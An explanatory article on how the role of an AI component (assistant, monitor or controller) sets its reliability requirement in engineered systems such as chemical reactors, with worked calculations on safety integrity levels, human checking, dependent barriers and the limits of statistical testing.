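# Reliability Requirements for AI as Assistant, Monitor or Controller in Engineered Systems

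## AI components, reliability and safety in engineering

In an engineered system, an AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. Older systems use rules that a programmer wrote. In a chemical plant, a vehicle or a power network, an AI component can be an assistant that advises a person, a monitor that watches for abnormal conditions, or a controller that changes the physical process without a person approving each action. How reliable it has to be depends a good deal on its role. Engineers developed the terms and calculations for reliability by working on relays, pumps and conventional software. Most of these also apply to AI, but some suit trained models poorly.

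### From sensor to actuator

Automated machinery runs on control loops. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual arrangement. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures the result. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. Operators can monitor the process and change the set points on screens. Some systems have no automatic link from sensor to actuator, so a person reads the values and decides what to do.

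An invented plant with round figures illustrates this. A chemical reactor holds a reaction that gives off heat, and a cooling loop removes the heat using a temperature sensor, a controller and a valve on the cooling water. Twice a year, on average, a fault such as a stopped pump or a blocked line disturbs the cooling. Unless a person or a machine corrects the disturbance within 20 minutes, it leads to a runaway, in which the rising temperature speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases more heat. The tolerable rate is one runaway in 1,000 years.

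Hazardous processes often have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment used only to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators so that a fault in the ordinary control system does not also disable the protection. Historically, as NIST notes, designers kept the two systems physically separate and unconnected, though some newer products let them communicate.

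Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that sense and control physical processes. It differs from office IT less in its hardware than in what its owners can tolerate. Staff can reboot an office server that hangs, but they often cannot reboot a controller in the middle of a continuous process, where outages are planned days or weeks ahead. Late data is an annoyance in an office but can be unacceptable in a control loop. NIST puts the typical life of IT equipment at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15, with thorough testing before each software change. A model that its supplier replaces every few months, and whose response time varies with the load on a distant data centre, is normal for office software but poorly suited to a plant.

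### Programmed and trained behaviour

Suppose a programmer writes the rule for the reactor's cooling valve. The specification might require the valve to open by a fixed amount for each degree above the set point. A colleague can read the code, trace each line to a requirement, and fix a mistake by changing little more than the faulty line.

To train a model for the same job, engineers collect records of temperatures, flows and valve positions, or build a simulated reactor to train it in. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the records or score well in the simulation, so no line of code contains the rule. The safety consultancy Adelard, in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, concludes that the training data is in effect the specification, and that it will probably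 differ in places from what the designers intended. A trained model is also harder to repair, because retraining it on better data alters its behaviour on every input, including those it handled well before, and nobody can predict the side effects for all but the simplest models.

Trained models vary greatly in how readily engineers can show that they meet safety requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, distinguishes them by whether science already explains the relationship the model has learned. If it does, the model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets the requirements. This is harder when the physics is too complex or too difficult to observe, and engineers often turn to AI in these cases.

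Most of the models that plants are likely to use stop learning before installation, because a component that keeps changing would need new evidence of safety after each change. A fixed model can still become less accurate through drift, as heat exchangers foul, sensors age and feedstock changes until the plant no longer resembles the training data. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, identifies drift as one of the significant risks of bringing AI into OT.

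### Reliability, safety and availability

In engineering, a system can be reliable without being safe, and vice versa. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), reliability means an AI system's dependable performance of its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", a definition ISO/IEC take from the standard IEC 61508. Availability is the share of time for which a system is ready to do its job.

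An automatic trip that shuts a reactor down when it detects overheating is unreliable if it also fires every week for no reason. The false trips ruin the reactor's availability, but the trip never fails to stop a runaway, so engineers would still call it safe, with one reservation. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, points out that a false trip and the restart after it can create hazards of their own. In its example, a railway signalling system trips without cause. Staff must then direct the trains by hand, and a tired or hurried person may send two into the same section of track.

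Conversely, software can be reliable but unsafe when it meets a bad specification. Suppose the reactor's chemistry becomes unstable at 100 °C, but the requirements mistakenly set the limit at 120 °C. Cooling software could enforce that limit for ten years without a deviation and still let the reactor reach unstable temperatures.

That mistake also shows the difference between verification and validation. Verification compares a product with its specification, and the cooling software would pass. Validation compares the product with what its users and surroundings need, and the software would fail if the validation were competent. For conventional software, engineers have a written specification to use in both.

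### Random and systematic failure

Random failures occur when hardware wears out, as when a seal leaks or a resistor burns through. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a large population of seals or resistors fails at a fairly steady rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacture or procedures, such as a wrong temperature limit, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone removes the cause. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions, began with random hardware faults and, according to ISO/IEC, turned towards systematic ones as software took over those functions.

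The errors of a trained model are in principle systematic, because a fixed model given the same readings will normally make the same mistake. (Models that generate text usually add some randomness when choosing words.) But nobody can list all the inputs that lead to error, so Adelard find it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random and give them a rate.

Seals wear out at much the same rate from year to year if service conditions stay the same. A model's error rate, however, depends on how often the plant produces inputs that the model handles badly, so one change of feedstock can suddenly multiply it. Duplication is also much less useful for models. Two independent pumps that each fail once in 100 starts fail together about once in 10,000, but two copies of a model that fails once in 100 times also fail together once in 100 if they receive the same readings, because they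 make the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual reliabilities gave the wrong result.

### Two measures and four levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. It uses two scales. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. The dangerous failure rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour of a function that works continuously or is often called on. The table shows the bands for each level, as given by the testing and certification company Intertek (2026), and converts them into plainer units.

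| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | In other words | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | In other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | one failure in 10 to 100 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in about 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | one in 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | one in 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
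| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | one in 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

There are two scales because some faults can stay hidden much longer than others. A shutdown valve may stand idle for years. If it seizes, the fault has no effect until the valve is needed, and a routine test may well find it first. The relevant measure is therefore the probability that the valve is in a failed state when a demand arrives. Other functions keep the process safe continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces IEC text, gives burner control in a furnace and fly-by-wire control of an aircraft as examples. A dangerous failure of such a function leads to a hazard unless some other protection intervenes, so the relevant measure is how often such failures occur.

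A short calculation shows how much this changes. Lundteigen and Rausand define the average probability of failure on demand as the average of PFD(t), the chance that the function has failed by time t, over the interval τ between tests:

PFD_avg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt

If hidden dangerous failures occur at a small constant rate λ, the probability of failure on demand, PFD(t), is roughly λt and averages about λτ/2 over a test interval τ. A device that has two dangerous failures per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) has an average PFD of about 0.0088, which falls in SIL 2. The frequency of hazardous events is the average PFD times the demand rate, so with one demand every ten years the device allows about one event in 1,140 years. In continuous service, each dangerous failure can become a hazardous event, so the same device could allow one event in 57 years, which meets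 only SIL 1.

The formula assumes that the device works at the start of each interval and that a test would reveal a failure. Neither assumption holds for a systematic fault in a trained model. The fault is present from the first hour, and testing more often does not reduce it. A yearly test reveals the fault only if it includes an input that triggers it.

IEC 61508 sets the border between low and high demand at one demand a year. The example reactor, with two disturbances a year, therefore falls just on the high-demand side, although its protection is idle for months at a time. The border is a convention. Lundteigen and Rausand question why it should lie there, and add that the probability of failure on demand remains usable over part of the high-demand range. According to a note from the same university, NTNU, the process-industry version of the standard, IEC 61511, permits either measure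 in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on choosing between them. For a protective function that responds to rare disturbances, the probability of failure on demand is the more natural measure, as long as tests are more frequent than disturbances. Otherwise, a disturbance is likely to reveal a hidden fault before a test does.

### What counts as a failure

Both measures are counts of failures, so they depend on a rule for deciding what is a failure. For conventional equipment, the specification provides that rule. Trained models often have no complete specification, and Adelard argue that this is close to inevitable, because if engineers could state the correct output for every possible input, they could probably build the function without AI. A model trained to imitate a slow but trusted simulation is an exception, because the simulation supplies the right answer. No such reference exists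 for recognising a damaged pipe in a photograph or finding the cheapest way to run a plant, so engineers cannot list every way the model could fail.

A model can meet its requirements and still do something its owners dislike, because the requirements were vague. If the requirement for the reactor is to hold the temperature within a band at the lowest cost, a controller that opens and shuts the valve every few seconds may satisfy it and wear the valve out within a month. A model can also act correctly but appear to malfunction. For example, it may close the valve just as the temperature starts to rise, because it has detected signs that the rise will reverse by itself. The operator cannot quickly tell whether the model has correctly predicted the reversal or malfunctioned, and may intervene in either case.

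Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They list the lack of an agreed failure definition first among the challenges for AI. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, yet no single part appears to have failed. They would also count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by invalid reasoning, a much stricter standard than a plant engineer would apply to a simple device such as a thermostat. Two teams using different definitions of failure could report very different reliabilities for the same model from the same logs.

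Narrower requirements help somewhat. Engineers can specify the range of inputs on which a model must perform and the error rate they will accept there, with a tighter limit for missed defects than for false alarms. They can also define failure at the level of the plant. In the example reactor, nobody can specify the ideal valve position for every combination of readings, but people can agree on whether a cooling disturbance was corrected within 20 minutes. Engineers can then count failures, though they may never learn which feature of the model was responsible. Adelard therefore expects the case for using AI to rest mainly on the whole system's ability to tolerate or catch the model's errors, while still requiring some evidence that the model is usually right.

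## How an AI component's role sets its reliability requirement

The role of an AI component depends on what must happen between its output and a physical effect, whatever the supplier calls the product. An assistant's output affects the process only if a person acts on it, and a monitor's report has an effect only if someone responds to it. A controller's output affects the process directly, limited only by the physics of the plant and any guard, which is a mechanism (usually conventional) that checks or limits the AI component.

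One trained model can serve in all three roles. Suppose a model predicts the temperature of the example reactor ten minutes ahead. It is an assistant if it suggests a valve position to the operator, a monitor if it raises an alarm when the predicted temperature is too high, and a controller if it moves the valve. The model makes the same errors in each role, but an operator can question a suggestion before acting on it. If the monitor fails to raise an alarm, the operator has nothing to question, and if the controller moves the valve wrongly, the movement has already happened by the time anyone sees it.

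The reliability requirement also depends on whether people have time to check the AI's output. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, separates safety-significant AI systems by whether people can verify the output before anyone acts on it. It notes that a human check may be technically possible but still take too long. At the reactor, where an uncorrected disturbance leads to a runaway after 20 minutes, a careful review that takes half an hour would finish too late to prevent it.

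### Hard cases

Suppose the reactor's operators receive a recommended valve position every few minutes and press "accept" each time. The component is still an assistant, since the valve does not move until someone presses the button. But if the operators would accept any recommendation, the button only adds a delay, and engineers should give the operators no credit when they calculate how reliable the component must be. Engineers need to know how often operators reject wrong advice. A long record of acceptance does not show this, because the advice may have been right every time. Including an operator who accepts everything may change who takes the blame for a runaway without making one less likely. Adelard observe that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", while expecting that person to resolve problems that are hard to identify or explain.

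A monitor that can shut down the plant without anyone's approval is a controller. Product labels often don't make clear whether a monitor can do this. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has examined AI for "real-time monitoring" of nuclear power plants, a term that could describe either a display or an automatic shutdown.

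A trip function, however, can only move the plant towards its safe state, so its main dangerous failure is not acting when a disturbance occurs. Engineers can measure that failure per demand. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) states that a model must allow per-demand failures only at steps where there is a demand, or its probabilities will be wrong. Unwanted trips need a separate limit, set as a number per year. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion to the consultancy's study for the British regulator, lists an AI trip function among the uses where the wider system can limit the risk to an acceptable level, provided that a conventional system or an operator backs it up.

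An optimiser that writes set points within limits is a controller as well. Conventional software may clip its set points to a permitted range before they reach the control loop. If every combination of set points within the range is safe, a bad choice wastes money but cannot cause a runaway, and the safety requirement moves from the optimiser to whatever enforces the range. Adelard's possible sources for such bounds include the format of the output itself, a cap in conventional software, and a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. It can be hard to show that every combination is safe. A set point of 85 °C might be harmless while the cooling pumps run but leave operators only 12 minutes to respond, instead of 20, when a pump stops. Engineers therefore have to examine the permitted range under disturbed conditions too, and consider rapid changes of set point within it.

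When an AI assistant drafts code for the cooling controller, a person approves the draft once, and the code then acts every second for years. The code therefore needs the reliability of a controller, even though the generative model that wrote it is an assistant. Review, testing and simulation can catch the model's mistakes before the code operates the valve, and none of these checks has to finish within 20 minutes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC place tools for designing and maintaining safety systems in a category where people can verify the output but an undetected error could significantly affect safety. They ask whether such a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means.

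Suppose that engineers at the example plant install one new version of the code a year, and that any dangerous fault they overlook causes one runaway before someone removes it. If one draft in ten contains such a fault, review and testing together must catch 99% of the faulty drafts to keep the plant to one runaway in 1,000 years. A worse model would be acceptable with better testing. Adelard make a similar point about AI that searches for the best design: it can fail most of the time as long as the engineers evaluating its designs reliably pick out the good one.

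Some advice affects safety by changing how often disturbances occur, even though it does not concern the response to them. In an example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI system analyses maintenance data from a nuclear reactor's turbine plant and recommends less maintenance. The turbine may then trip more often without good cause, and each trip may lead to a reactor trip, so the reactor's protection has to work more often than it should, although few people would list the software among the plant's safety systems. If similar advice doubled the disturbances at the example reactor from two to four a year, the combined protection against a runaway would need to be half as likely to fail per disturbance to meet the same target.

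### Requirements for the example reactor

The reactor has two cooling disturbances a year and a tolerable rate of 0.001 runaways a year, so people and machines together must not fail to correct more than one disturbance in 2,000. How reliable an AI component must be depends on what else could correct the disturbance. A real reactor would probably also have a safety instrumented system, but the calculations here leave it out to make the effect of the AI component's role easier to see.

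Suppose that an assistant diagnoses each disturbance and recommends a response. A runaway then requires a disturbance, wrong advice, and an operator who follows it:

runaways per year = disturbances per year × probability of wrong advice × share of wrong advice that operators do not catch

If operators catch 95% of the wrong advice, 2 × p × 0.05 must not exceed 0.001, so p, the probability that the assistant's advice is wrong, can be at most 0.01, or one in 100. If operators catch only half, p can be at most one in 1,000. Both catch rates are assumptions, and a plant would have to measure its own. Advice counts as wrong here only if following it would lead to a runaway. A recommendation to overcool the reactor might spoil a batch, but it would not count. The calculation also assumes that operators always carry out good advice correctly and that, after rejecting bad advice, they find the right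 response in time.

A monitor matters only for the disturbances that operators would otherwise miss. If there are two disturbances a year and operators notice 80% of them unaided, they miss 0.4 a year. To keep the disturbances missed by both operators and monitor to at most 0.001 a year, the monitor's probability of a miss, m, must satisfy 2 × 0.2 × m ≤ 0.001, so m can be at most 0.0025, or one miss in 400.

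That figure has to cover every step from the disturbance to the corrected valve, including the operators' response to the alarm. If they mishandle one alarm in 500, that uses up 0.002 of the 0.0025, and the model can miss only about one disturbance in 2,000. If they mishandle one in 100, no model is good enough, because even a perfect one would leave 0.004 runaways a year, or one every 250 years. The designers would then gain more by automating the response than by improving the model.

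The same calculation applies to assistants and monitors, but the human contribution is defined differently. For an assistant, it is the share of wrong answers that operators catch, and for a monitor, it is the share of disturbances that operators notice without help.

| Share that people catch or notice | Wrong answers or misses allowed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 400 |
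| 95% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 20 |

If operators always accept the component's advice, the top row applies. In the bottom row, the component can be wrong one time in 20, but the operators provide almost all the safety, so the plant's owner might reasonably question whether the component is worth having.

A controller acts continuously, so it can start a runaway as well as fail to prevent one. If no guard or person corrects it in time, each dangerous failure becomes a hazardous event. A limit of 0.001 hazardous events a year, divided by 8,760 hours, therefore allows about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which is at the demanding end of the SIL 2 band for continuous operation. If engineers divide this limit equally between the two kinds of failure, the controller may mishandle at most one disturbance in 4,000 and start at most one runaway in 2,000 years.

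If the controller sets the valve once a second, it takes 3,600 actions an hour, and the limit works out at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ dangerous failures per action, or roughly one in 32 billion. A controller that chooses correctly 99.999% of the time would make about 315 wrong choices a year, and its error rate would be some 300,000 times the limit per action. It might still be safe, because the limit covers only dangerous failures and not every wrong choice is dangerous.

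### Failures per hour and errors per action

A single wrong action cannot cause a runaway in this reactor, although the limit per action assumes that it can. If the valve closes for one second, the temperature hardly changes, because the contents of the vessel take much longer to heat up. A runaway requires about 20 minutes without enough cooling, or 1,200 wrong actions in a row. If each action independently had a one in 100 chance of being wrong, the probability that all 1,200 actions in a given run would be wrong is 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. Such a controller would take about 36 wrong actions an hour, with little effect on the temperature.

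In practice, errors tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes two mechanisms. Successive inputs to a program usually follow a path, and when the path enters a region where the program fails, it often stays there for a while. A failure may also corrupt the program's internal state, making further failures more likely. A reactor's temperature illustrates the first mechanism. It changes little from one second to the next, so a model that responds wrongly now will probably respond wrongly a second later, and may continue to do so for 20 minutes.

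Engineers should therefore count dangerous episodes. A controller that had one episode of 1,200 wrong actions every 1,000 years would just meet the reactor's target, although its average error rate would be 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ per action, or 1,200 times the limit calculated above. A second controller with the same average error rate that made its errors one at a time would cause no runaways. The rate of dangerous failures per hour would distinguish these two controllers, which have the same accuracy per action.

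Accuracy per action matters where one action can do irreversible harm. If a crane releases its load at the wrong moment, the mistake can't be corrected, so engineers would count failures per lift. For a reactor, whether accuracy per action matters depends on how quickly the process responds. The same control software could need a very different accuracy per action in a smaller vessel that heats up in seconds.

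An hourly failure rate also depends on assumptions. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), which concerns reliability claims based on past operation, treats software failures as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random but at a steady average rate. It assumes, among other things, that the process that triggers the errors does not change statistically over time, and that the system restarts after a failure and continues. A new feedstock at the reactor would violate the first assumption, so the requirement has to include the operating domain, the conditions under which the component is meant and shown to work.

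### The argument that advice needs less reliability

The calculations seem to support a common view that AI can be less reliable if it only gives advice. Adelard generally associate advisory systems with low risk, but they add that one could pose a high risk if it might mislead operators about a critical decision. Set out in full, the argument for a lower requirement runs as follows:

1. The output has no physical effect unless a person acts on it.
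2. The person examines each output before acting.
3. The person recognises most of the outputs that are wrong.
4. After rejecting a wrong output, the person finds a right response in time.
5. The person does not fail for the same reasons as the model.
6. A hazardous event therefore requires separate failures by the model and the person, so the model can fail more often than it could if it acted alone.

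The definition of an assistant guarantees only that its output has no effect until someone acts on it. Any further guarantee depends on the people, the plant and how they interact, so a supplier cannot establish it by testing the model.

Workload partly determines whether a person examines every output. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a project in which ONR and other regulators discussed possible AI applications with nuclear companies. One proposal used AI to inspect radiographs of welds, with a target of detecting 90% of the defects that require action, at a 95% confidence level. A radiographer would review every film on which the AI had found such a defect, but only a periodic sample of the films it had cleared. The radiographer would therefore correct most false alarms but would usually not catch a defect the AI had missed.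 If the sample were one cleared film in 20, at least 95% of the missed defects would receive no human inspection. The AI would act as an assistant when it reported a defect, but would make the final decision on most of the films it cleared.

A person who examines an output may still miss an error in it. Adelard distinguish failures that are obvious to a person or a conventional guard from those that are plausible or are found only through detailed analysis. For safety-critical functions, they rate the risk as medium if failures are detectable and high if they are not. Omissions are particularly hard to detect. If an assistant summarises the reactor's alarms and leaves out the one that matters, the operator sees a clear and accurate summary of the others.

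The reasons for buying an assistant can also weaken the human check on it. Adelard question whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to identify wrong information, especially if the owner introduced AI to increase throughput or to employ less skilled staff. They argue that operators need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. At the reactor, an operator who correctly rejects a recommendation to close the valve still has to work out which pump has stopped and how to restore the flow, and may be out of practice after following the assistant for five years.

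### Dependence between barriers

In safety engineering, a barrier is anything that can stop a fault from becoming a hazardous event. The model's advice and the operator's judgement are two barriers against a runaway, and the calculation for the assistant multiplied their chances of failure. The exact rule is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(person fails, given that the model has failed)

The last term is often much larger than the person's ordinary failure rate. Suppose the reactor's managers test their operators by planting errors in the advice, and the operators catch 95%. In service, half of the assistant's wrong answers come from a faulty temperature sensor. The operators read the same sensor on their screens, so they catch only 10% of these errors, and their overall catch rate falls to 52.5%. With one wrong answer in 100, the plant would have a runaway about every 105 years, and the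 assistant would have to improve to about one wrong answer in 950 to meet the target.

A monitor can have the same problem. Operators may notice 80% of all disturbances but fewer of the ones the monitor misses, which are likely to be subtle, such as a slow loss of flow through a partly blocked line. If operators notice only 40% of those, the monitor must miss no more than one disturbance in 1,200, rather than the one in 400 calculated earlier. If they notice none, the limit is one in 2,000.

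Barriers are more independent when they use different sources of evidence. At the example reactor, a second temperature sensor on its own cable would let operators detect errors caused by the first. ONR describe another proposal, which uses a camera and an AI component to find particular items in nuclear waste. The component detects about 80% of them, and a separate detector without AI checks the radioactivity of the items it has identified. Poor lighting may make the camera's images misleading, but it will not affect the gamma rays that the detector measures. However, because the detector checks items that the AI has picked out, it would reveal a wrong identification more readily than an overlooked item.

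Adding a second AI component gives less assurance than adding a different kind of sensor. Engineers can train two versions on different parts of the data or present the data in a different order. Adelard accept that this may produce some diversity, but the effect is unpredictable, and each version needs its own tests. Small variations in training also don't correct incomplete requirements or incorrect training data, which are more significant common causes of failure. If none of the reactor's records includes a blocked cooling line, neither version will have been trained on one. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC extend the concern to whole fleets, since reactors that use the same AI system could all have the same fault.

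The case for a lower requirement therefore rests on independent barriers. A person who reviews advice is only one kind of barrier, and a controller can have barriers too. If a trip system with its own sensors stopped 99 in 100 of the controller's dangerous failures, the controller could have one every ten years and the reactor would still meet its target. With no trip system, an assistant whose advice operators always accept could fail only once in 2,000 disturbances, or once in 1,000 years at two disturbances a year. In this comparison, the controller has the less strict requirement even though it moves the valve directly.

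### Three justifications for using an AI component

Adelard set out three claims an operator can make to justify an AI component: its failure is tolerable, other parts of the system prevent its failure from causing harm, or its benefits outweigh its risks. Different hazards can call for different claims. At the example reactor, the operator might tolerate batches spoiled by overcooling, rely on a cap to stop dangerous set points, and weigh the remaining risk against the component's benefits.

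Failure is tolerable if no output of the component, however wrong, can lead to a hazard. The component may have no safety function, no influence on safety functions, or no way to produce an unsafe output, as with an optimiser confined to safe set points. To make this claim, engineers must know every possible output and every route by which an output could affect the plant. The turbine maintenance example shows how easily they could overlook a route. Even software that only analyses logs can mislead the person who reads the analysis. The claim becomes harder to support as a component gains autonomy, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions it might plan.

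This claim is no evidence that the component performs well. Adelard note that a random number generator confined to the same safe range would also satisfy it. British nuclear operators must show that risks are both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so they have to explain why the AI is preferable to a conventional component.

If the component can cause a hazard, the operator may claim that something else will catch the failure. The calculations for the example reactor, including their assumptions about human performance and independence, apply to this claim. The plant needs a fallback as well as a way to detect the failure. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a safe state or a person who takes over. Adelard think a conventional replacement is unlikely to exist, because an operator that had one would normally use it instead of AI. This argument is convincing for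 a task such as recognising damage in photographs, but less so for a cooling loop, where an ordinary temperature controller could take over with some loss of efficiency. Adelard accept elsewhere that a conventional system can provide useful redundancy when AI merely improves on its performance.

The remaining claim is that the AI may cause harm but prevents a greater harm. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. An AI system doing this work might damage the containment, but that risk could be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose.

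Suppose the example reactor currently has 0.0008 runaways a year, and an assistant would prevent 0.0005 of these while causing 0.0001 new ones. The total would fall by half, to 0.0004. That reduction is a strong case for the assistant, unless a spare cooling pump would achieve it more simply. At a more dangerous plant with 0.0030 runaways a year, an assistant that halved the total would prevent more accidents, but the remaining 0.0015 would still exceed the tolerable rate. Adelard accept the argument from benefits only where the resulting risk is tolerable.

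Both examples assume that someone knows the figures. ONR caution that there is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives. They also want the comparison to cover the system's whole life, including any loss of operator skill. An owner can probably estimate the present rate of disturbances from the plant's records. It is much harder to estimate how many accidents a new assistant will cause, and the argument from benefits depends equally on that number.

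Adelard consider it infeasible at present, in all but the simplest applications, for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. ONR, who commissioned that study, are somewhat more hopeful about complete systems and report indications that suitable architectures may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. In one proposal from ONR's project, an AI component would watch falling drops of radioactive sludge on video, estimate how runny the sludge was, and advise staff how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary target was only to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. ONR explain that in some of the project's proposals the AI played no significant part in the overall operation, and other steps partly mitigated its failures. An error rate of up to one in three would be unacceptable if the component's output alone decided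 when to stop filling.

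## What testing and field experience can show

The example reactor's limits range from one wrong answer in 100 for a well-checked assistant to one runaway in 1,000 years for a controller with no guard. A component could meet its limit even if no one can demonstrate that it does. The most direct evidence is a long run of trials without a failure, and a short calculation gives the length needed.

### Failure-free trials

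If a component fails with probability p in each trial, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim 95% confidence, engineers choose n so that a component exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. Writing C for the confidence and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of one in 100, n is 298.07, so the component must pass 299 trials. When p is small, n at 95% confidence is close to 3/p. For a failure rate, the required time without a failure is likewise about 3 divided by the rate.

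| Requirement | Limit | Failure-free evidence at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, operators catch 95% of errors | 1 in 100 | 299 trials |
| Monitor, operators notice 80% of disturbances | 1 in 400 | about 1,200 trials |
| Assistant or monitor, no help from people | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 trials |
| Controller with no guard | 1 runaway in 1,000 years | about 3,000 plant-years |
| Function limited to 10⁻⁹ failures an hour | 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

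A component that meets the requirement can still fail the test, because the 95% limits only how often a component that is too unreliable would pass. An assistant that is wrong 1 time in 200, half the allowed error rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing all 299 trials. Engineers can improve its chances by allowing one failure, but they then need 473 trials, and they have to choose the rule before they start.

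With two real disturbances a year, one plant would take 150 years to provide 299 trials, so most trials have to be simulated. A simulator running in real time could stage 1,200 disturbances of 20 minutes each in about 17 days. A controller needs much more testing, because it can start a runaway in any hour of normal operation. A hundred simulators, each running 100 times faster than the plant, would cover 3,000 years of operation in under four months. The results depend on the accuracy of the simulator, which may leave out the conditions that make the component fail.

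Testing can identify poor components much sooner, and a poor driving system can be rejected without millions of miles of driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had only six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

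### The limits of testing

The usual limit for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces this limit to a rule that such failures must be so unlikely that none is expected in the 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights made by all aircraft of one type over their lifetime.

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot show that software meets a limit like this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this limit would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

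Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's failure record as programmers remove its bugs, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the curve reached the target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams each write a version of a program, then use the majority output. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million executions, at least two fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

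Testing also cannot establish that versions of better software fail independently. If two versions each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ an hour, the joint rate is about 1,000 times what it would be if they failed independently. Yet a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

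R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

On test evidence alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Stronger claims require strong beliefs held before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, observers who want a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially have to believe in the million hours before they start. Mathematical proofs can establish some properties of some neural networks for every input in a stated range, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description, and the real plant may differ from it.

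Slow systems are an exception. In one case Butler and Finelli calculate, a system with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while a system with one input a month would need about 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They add that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to check whether each answer was right. The reactor's assistant and monitor are slow systems because they handle only two disturbances a year, but its controller acts every second.

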